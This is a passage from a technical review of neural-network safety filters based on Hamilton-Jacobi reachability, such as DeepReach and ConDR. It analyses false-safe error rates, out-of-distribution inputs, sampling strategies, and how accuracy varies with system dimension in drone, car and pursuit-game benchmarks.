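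In one of Jang and Xiao's scenes with 40 disks, the network marked 784 unsafe grid points as safe, about one in every 100,000 grid points. They classified every grid point by whether its nearby disks lay within the trained ranges. All 784 fell outside those ranges, near oversized merged disks, and a range check that runs alongside the network flagged them. The check takes 1 millisecond per 1,024 queries on a graphics processor.

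This is the most direct evidence that leaving a trained range produces false-safe states, but it comes from a single scene. Neighbouring grid points tend to fail together, so the 784 points may amount to only a few separate errors. The perfect match is also weaker evidence if nearly all of the scene lay outside the ranges, because the errors would then have fallen there anyway.

The check can also flag many harmless inputs. In the quadrotor rooms with dense obstacles, merged spheres exceeded the trained range in 59 per cent of the windows. The network was mostly too cautious there. It recovered only 79 per cent of the reference safe set, and 0.16 per cent of its runs collided.

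A range check only compares inputs with specified limits, so it passes rare combinations of ordinary values. In Jang and Xiao's randomly drawn scenes, each disk has a 20 per cent chance of a radius above 0.25, so all six disks are that large in only about one in 16,000 six-disk scenes, and every such scene passes the check. To compensate, Jang and Xiao also draw arrangements uniformly from the allowed ranges and search for the worst ones.

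The check also cannot detect a change in something that is not an input, such as the vehicle's speed. Givens and colleagues tested this by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower by a fraction M while the filter kept the original model. ConDR's collision rate stayed about level until M reached roughly its safety margin ε, then rose. With ε = 0, ConDR failed almost as soon as DeepReach did. In theory, a network whose residual is at least ε everywhere tolerates any change in the Hamiltonian of up to ε. On Air3D, the speed change alters the Hamiltonian by up to 1.5M times the slope of the value in position, so the observed threshold of M ≈ ε matches the theory only roughly. The overlap with the true tube also fell roughly in proportion to ε.

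*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) disturbs the dynamics of a simulated Dubins car at run time, so the car moves differently than it did in training. The paper tests the effect of that change and gives no error rate for states outside a sampled box.

### Training data with few unsafe states

The clearest controlled test of missing data comes from safety filters that use camera images. A learned world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the list changes under each action. The filter computes a safety value from these predictions, which can be far too optimistic where training data is missing. In one example, the model predicted that a car entering an unfamiliar failure region would jump to a safe place.

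In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) varied how much unsafe data a latent safety filter received. Their Dubins car had to avoid a disk of radius 0.5 metres, and a grid solution supplied the true labels. Each training set combined 1,000 trajectories that never entered the unsafe set with a varying number of random ones.

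The remedy uses ten additional networks that predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce, so the filter treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states marked safe and the share of unsafe states marked unsafe. A filter that gives every state the same label scores 0.50.

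| Random trajectories | Unsafe share of the data | Plain filter | Filter that avoids disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With 50 random trajectories, the plain filter marked 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, while the filter that avoids disagreement marked 5 per cent. The balanced accuracies imply that the share of safe states marked safe fell from about 98 to 93 per cent. From 181 safe starts with the car pointed at the obstacle, the plain filter kept 63 per cent of runs safe, and the filter that avoids disagreement kept 82 per cent safe.

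These results show that missing data can cause large false-safe errors, but the rates do not carry over to DeepReach. Seo and colleagues learned the car's motion, the definition of failure and the value from the same data, so all three could be wrong. DeepReach receives the exact equations of motion and the exact margin. The dip at 100 trajectories also suggests that results vary noticeably between training runs.

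The number of unsafe states that pass as safe also depends on the disagreement threshold. In a separate test where the training data never entered the failure region, 4.9 per cent of unsafe states passed at the calibrated threshold, and 56 per cent passed when it was raised by 0.3. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction on familiar trajectories, which guarantees a limit on false alarms for familiar data but not on missed hazards for unfamiliar data.

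Seo and colleagues also had to make an exception at the edge of the map. The car could escape the disk by driving off the map, where the networks disagreed, so they used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there. This was sound because the only obstacle was in the middle, but it would be dangerous if there were a hazard just outside the map.

### Drawing samples along trajectories

In August 2026, Park and Tu proposed choosing training points by simulation. Each simulated trajectory starts at a random state in the box with the full horizon remaining and follows the control and disturbance that the current network selects, with a little random noise. Any point on the trajectory can become a training point.

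This improves the coverage in two ways. Trajectories can leave the box, so training includes states outside it, each paired with the time remaining when the vehicle gets there. The values of states near the edge depend on the values at these outside states. More samples also fall where trajectories converge, as on the false crest at the notched wall. However, the noise is small, so training provides little coverage of manoeuvres that the current network never selects.

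Park and Tu compared this with uniform sampling, using the same network design and number of training points. It reduced the relative error in value from 0.062 to 0.027 on the three-variable pursuit game and from 1.77 to 0.10 on a 40-variable problem. In the pursuit game, the share of states marked safe that led to a collision under the learned control and disturbance fell from about 3.0 to 1.5 per cent. The comparison does not separate the effect of samples outside the box from that of a better distribution inside it. Choosing more points inside the box where the residual was large gave higher relative errors than uniform sampling on both problems, 0.070 and 2.25.

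Lower value errors do not necessarily mean better labels. In Park and Tu's version of the vertical drone problem, a drone one metre above the floor and falling at 4 metres per second ends up 2.2 metres below the floor after 1.2 seconds, even at full thrust. The sampled box extends only half a metre below the floor, so the size of the negative value depends on states outside the box. But the value's sign is determined when the drone crosses the floor, which is inside the box.

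Trajectory sampling worked poorly on the seven-variable racing car, with an overlap score of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for uniform sampling and 0.96 for a DeepReach network trained with simulated labels. Park and Tu attribute this to unstable simulations at high speed, which sent training points to states the real car would not reach. They tried moving stray points back to the limits of the box, but this crowded samples along the edges. Discarding the stray points removed mostly the later parts of trajectories, including the outside states that values near the edge depend on.

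## What low-dimensional comparisons say about larger systems

Most direct counts of false-safe states come from systems with two or three variables. To check whether these counts carry over to larger systems, researchers need a reference that doesn't require a full grid.

### References without a full grid

A network can be tested on a high-dimensional problem whose true value depends on only a few variables. Air6D describes the Air3D pursuit game with six variables, the position and heading of each vehicle. Shifting or rotating both vehicles together doesn't change the distance between them or their options, so the true value depends on only three relative variables. The value at any six-variable state can therefore be read from a three-variable grid. Bansal and Tomlin checked a six-variable network this way in 2020, and Givens and colleagues used the same relation to count wrong labels.

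The network has to learn this symmetry from samples, so Air6D tests whether extra inputs cause errors, but not whether the network can learn a value function that varies in six independent ways. The reduction fails when absolute position matters, for example if the vehicles are in a room with walls.

Another option is to choose dynamics that split into smaller systems. A car's position along each axis changes at a rate that depends only on its speed and heading, so each position variable forms a "self-contained subsystem" with the heading, meaning a group of variables whose motion depends on no variables outside the group. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) constructs exact sets for the full system from such groups, even when the groups share variables. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using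 Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) splits a ten-variable quadcopter into two systems of four variables and one of two. With 100 nodes per variable, this cuts the grid from 10²⁰ nodes to about 200 million.

The failure set also has to split in a suitable way. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) lists combinations for which the reconstruction is exact and others for which it is conservative. A conservative tube is a poor reference for counting false-safe states because it can contain safe states. A network that correctly marks those states safe would appear wrong.

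The largest systems with a reference solution have a simple structure. In the 40-variable problem in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers". Each subscriber has its own control and no effect on the others. The publisher and any one subscriber form a two-variable system, and all 39 pairs obey the same equations. Most robots do not split like this. When a quadrotor tilts, for instance, its acceleration changes in several directions. A low error on the publisher-subscriber system is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a typical 40-variable machine.

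A system with hidden structure can still be hard to train on. Plain DeepReach recovered 38.21 per cent of the true tube in this problem, compared with 97.14 per cent when training included labels from simulated control. Lee and colleagues trained plain DeepReach on the publisher-subscriber system with several learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. The best rate gave an intersection over union of 0.927, but the average was 0.523 with a standard deviation of 0.479, so some runs must have failed almost completely.

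If there is no disturbance, J ≤ V lets researchers bound the safe set from inside by searching for controls that avoid failure, as Jang and Xiao did for their ten-variable quadrotor. The states where the search fails remain undecided, and there can be many of them. In the 13-variable gate problem studied by Feng, two sampling-based controllers succeeded from 0.3 and 2.1 per cent of random states, while the learned controller succeeded from 4.82 per cent. If the better of the two sampling-based controllers had been used as the reference, at least 40 per cent of the network's correct safe labels would have looked wrong.

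A partial reference can also consist of states known to be unsafe. For three vehicles, *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) computes the tube for two vehicles and takes the union over all three pairs. As with the minimum over single obstacles, every state in the union is unsafe if the pairwise tubes are exact. However, the union leaves out states where each pair alone could avoid a collision but all three vehicles together cannot.

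The 2023 paper uses the union of the pairwise unsafe sets only as a visual check, but the union could also give a minimum count of false-safe states. A grid can solve the pair problem in three relative variables, so any state in the resulting union that a nine-variable network marks safe would be false-safe, to within the grid's accuracy.

### What runs show without a reference

For most large systems, researchers have only simulated runs under the network's own controller. A run from a state labeled safe can fail because the label is wrong or because the controller fails where a better one would have stayed safe. Without a disturbance, the share of failed runs is therefore only an upper limit on the share of wrong safe labels.

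When there is a disturbance, even this limit depends on how good the simulated opponent is. Teoh and colleagues measured the effect in a six-variable pursuit game for which they had a dynamic-programming solution. They started 100 runs from truly safe states with values below 0.1. The table shows the share of these runs in which the pursuer caught the evader. ISAACS is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a controller and an opponent together.

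| Evader's controller | DeepReach pursuer | MADR pursuer | Dynamic-programming pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| MADR | 1% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepReach | 45% | 58% | 71% |
| ISAACS | 20% | 55% | 60% |

The MADR evader would have seemed almost perfect if it had been tested only against the DeepReach pursuer. In a larger game, there is no dynamic-programming pursuer to check that result against. The same problem affects the paper's 13-variable quadrotor in wind. MADR had a safe rate of 98.9 per cent over 100,000 runs, but that figure holds only for the wind in the simulation.

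A statistical bound on the share of failures also does not show that any particular state is safe. In a three-vehicle test by Lin and Bansal in 2024, 731 of 3,684,118 runs from accepted states failed, or about 0.02 per cent. If all these failures came from a region that fills a thousandth of the accepted set, about one run in five from that region would end in a collision. Vehicles also do not visit states at random. A safety filter lets them approach the edge of the accepted set, where failures may be concentrated.

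### Three vehicles and nine variables

In their 2022 paper, Lin and Bansal applied the same level-shift procedure to problems of different sizes. It removed 26 per cent of the learned safe set for three cars with nine variables in total. For one car with three variables, it removed 0 per cent when the car had to avoid a disk and 10 per cent when it had to reach one. Lin and Bansal suggest that learned values are less accurate in systems with more dimensions.

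The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two single-car problems differ by ten percentage points despite having the same dynamics and the same number of variables. A few extreme errors can also determine the size of the shift. In the 2024 paper, lowering the required safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the accepted volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. The stricter requirement excluded almost a third of the larger set because of failures from about one state in 5,000.

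Chance in training also affects the results. In the three-aircraft problem that Singh and colleagues used, which has the same dynamics, the verified volume of the l + O_θ network had a standard deviation of 26.9 percentage points across trained copies, and a few copies had no verified volume. One network per problem is therefore too few to establish a trend.

There is better evidence that three vehicles create a new kind of error. Lin and Bansal retrained their nine-variable network on the outcomes of simulated runs, and the largest visible change was in states where the third vehicle was between the other two. Air3D and Air6D have no conflicts among three vehicles, so accurate labels in those games are little evidence that a network will label such conflicts correctly.

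Givens and colleagues compared filters on four systems, including a nine-variable problem with three cooperating vehicles and a 13-variable quadrotor. They had no reference for these two, so they chose starting states by distance from the failure set, without knowing whether those states were safe. The first three rows of the table give the share of sampled points where the residual had the optimistic sign or the value exceeded the margin. The other rows give the share of runs that ended in a collision.

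| Measure | Air3D | Air6D | Three vehicles, 9 variables | Quadrotor, 13 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic points, DeepReach | 25% | 52% | 49% | 49% |
| Optimistic points, MADR | 49% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Optimistic points, ConDR | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Collisions, no filter | 26.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Collisions, DeepReach | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Collisions, MADR | 21.9% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
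| Collisions, ConDR | 4.7% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Collisions, ConDR-MADR | 20.1% | 13.7% | 7.3% | 7.9% |

The share of points where DeepReach is optimistic stays close to half from six to 13 variables, but its optimistic errors get larger. About 1 per cent of samples have an optimistic error above 0.018 on Air3D, 0.056 on Air6D, 0.083 for the three vehicles and 0.231 for the quadrotor.

These levels are not directly comparable, because the residual is a rate and tends to be larger for faster systems. Two vehicles in Air3D or Air6D can approach each other at 1.5 metres per second. The three cars can approach each other at 1.2 metres per second, assuming they drive at the usual 0.6, and the quadrotor can approach its obstacle at about 7. Divided by these speeds, the levels are 1.2 per cent for Air3D, 3.7 for Air6D, 6.9 for the three cars and 3.3 for the quadrotor. These percentages rise with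 the number of variables up to nine and then fall. Training length also differed, with 15,000 iterations for the pursuit games, 60,000 for the three cars and 104,000 for the quadrotor.

Some of the collisions may have begun in states from which no control could have avoided them. However, the two larger problems have no adversary, so any start from which a run avoided collision was safe. All the filters ran from the same starts. In the three-vehicle problem, ConDR's runs collided from 4.2 per cent of them, so at most 4.2 per cent were unsafe. DeepReach's runs collided from 12.6 per cent, so at least 8.4 percentage points of its collisions began in safe states. For the quadrotor, at least 2.9 of DeepReach's 8.1 points did.

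This shows that the DeepReach filter failed from safe states, but not whether it intervened too late or steered badly. With three vehicles, DeepReach and ConDR both intervened in 5.2 per cent of time steps, so less frequent intervention does not explain why DeepReach collided more often. For the quadrotor, DeepReach intervened in 0.6 per cent of steps and ConDR in 1.4 per cent, which fits late intervention better than bad steering.

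### What the quadrotor's verified volume measures

Feng, Qiu and Bansal's quadrotor has 13 state variables and must avoid a vertical cylinder for one second. The verified safe volume was 71.26 per cent of the box with plain DeepReach and 93.69 per cent with labels from simulated control. Most of this difference cannot come from false-safe states.

At least 99.9 per cent of the verified states are safe, so at least 93.6 per cent of the box is safe and at most 6.4 per cent is unsafe. The failure set alone fills 3.09 per cent. States outside the obstacle but doomed to hit it therefore fill at most about 3.3 per cent of the box, and these are the states a network could most easily mislabel. Plain DeepReach's verified set is 22 percentage points smaller than the guided network's, and nearly all of that shortfall must be safe states. The paper describes the plain network as overly optimistic, so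 a large level shift probably discarded most of those safe states. Wrong labels or bad steering could have caused the collisions that set the shift.

The small unsafe share also affects how to interpret the 3.71 per cent false-safe rate that Lee and colleagues report for plain DeepReach on a 13-variable quadrotor. If they used the same box, a network that marked every state safe would be wrong about at most roughly 6.4 per cent of them. Their rate for the three-variable vertical drone was 81.38 per cent, but most of that box is unsafe, so a network that marked every state safe would have a very high rate there. Because the unsafe share differs so much between the two systems, comparing their rates cannot show how error changes with dimension.

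### Dimension or complexity

Feng, Qiu and Bansal argue that the data and computing time a problem needs depend mainly on its complexity, not its dimension. Their results for a seven-variable racing car support this. Plain DeepReach produced no verified safe set for the car, but it did produce one for the quadrotor, which has almost twice as many variables. The quadrotor's verified volume was 89.8 per cent with simulated labels from 5,000 starting states, while the car's was still zero with 150,000. Training took five hours for the car, three for the quadrotor and 2.8 for the 40-variable system.

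The car shows that dimension alone does not determine difficulty, but it does not show which kind of complexity matters. The car has a winding track, fast dynamics and a switch between two models of motion at half a metre per second, and the paper does not measure complexity independently of how hard the network was to train. The verified volumes of the car and the quadrotor are also on different scales. One competing method has a learned volume of 167 per cent on the car, so the car's percentages cannot be shares of the whole box, though they may be shares of the states on the track.

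A more controlled test changes the number of variables but keeps the underlying problem the same. Going from Air3D to Air6D raised DeepReach's false-safe rate almost sixfold, but the rates for MADR and ConDR fell slightly. Feng doubled the publisher-subscriber system from 40 to 80 variables and compared the labels with the exact solution. The false-positive rate fell from 2.65 to 2.12 per cent for DeepReach with simulated labels and from 2.32 to 2.10 per cent for Feng's own method, while the mean squared error roughly quadrupled for both methods. In these systems, extra dimensions made the values less accurate but did not consistently make the labels worse.

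Errors can also differ greatly between problems with the same number of variables. The six-variable game that Teoh and colleagues studied has a three-second horizon, compared with one second in Air6D. The true unsafe set filled 7.51 per cent of the region they measured, but DeepReach's filled only 4.60 per cent, so DeepReach must have marked at least 39 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. On Air6D it mislabelled 1.23 per cent, with a tenth as many training iterations. The games also differ in speed, turning rate and collision distance, so the longer horizon may not be the only cause.

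Teoh and colleagues give DeepReach an overlap score of 0.969 in this game. That score must describe the safe sets, because the two unsafe sets differ too much in size to score above 0.61. It therefore hides how poorly the unsafe sets match. ISAACS scored 0.928 on the same measure even though it missed about 95 per cent of the unsafe states.

Large errors clearly can occur in systems with few dimensions. It is much less certain that a network can stay accurate in many dimensions when the value function is simple, because the evidence comes from systems with symmetry or separable dynamics. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as having particular difficulty with systems that combine many dimensions with complex dynamics and constraints. A reference is also hardest to obtain for these systems.

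The three-vehicle problem could serve as an intermediate test. Its nine variables reduce to six when measured relative to one of the vehicles. A grid with 40 nodes per variable would have about 4.1 billion nodes, and one copy of the value function would take 16 gigabytes. The grid would be too coarse to verify labels near the boundary, but it could reveal large regions of false-safe states, including those that arise only when three vehicles meet.
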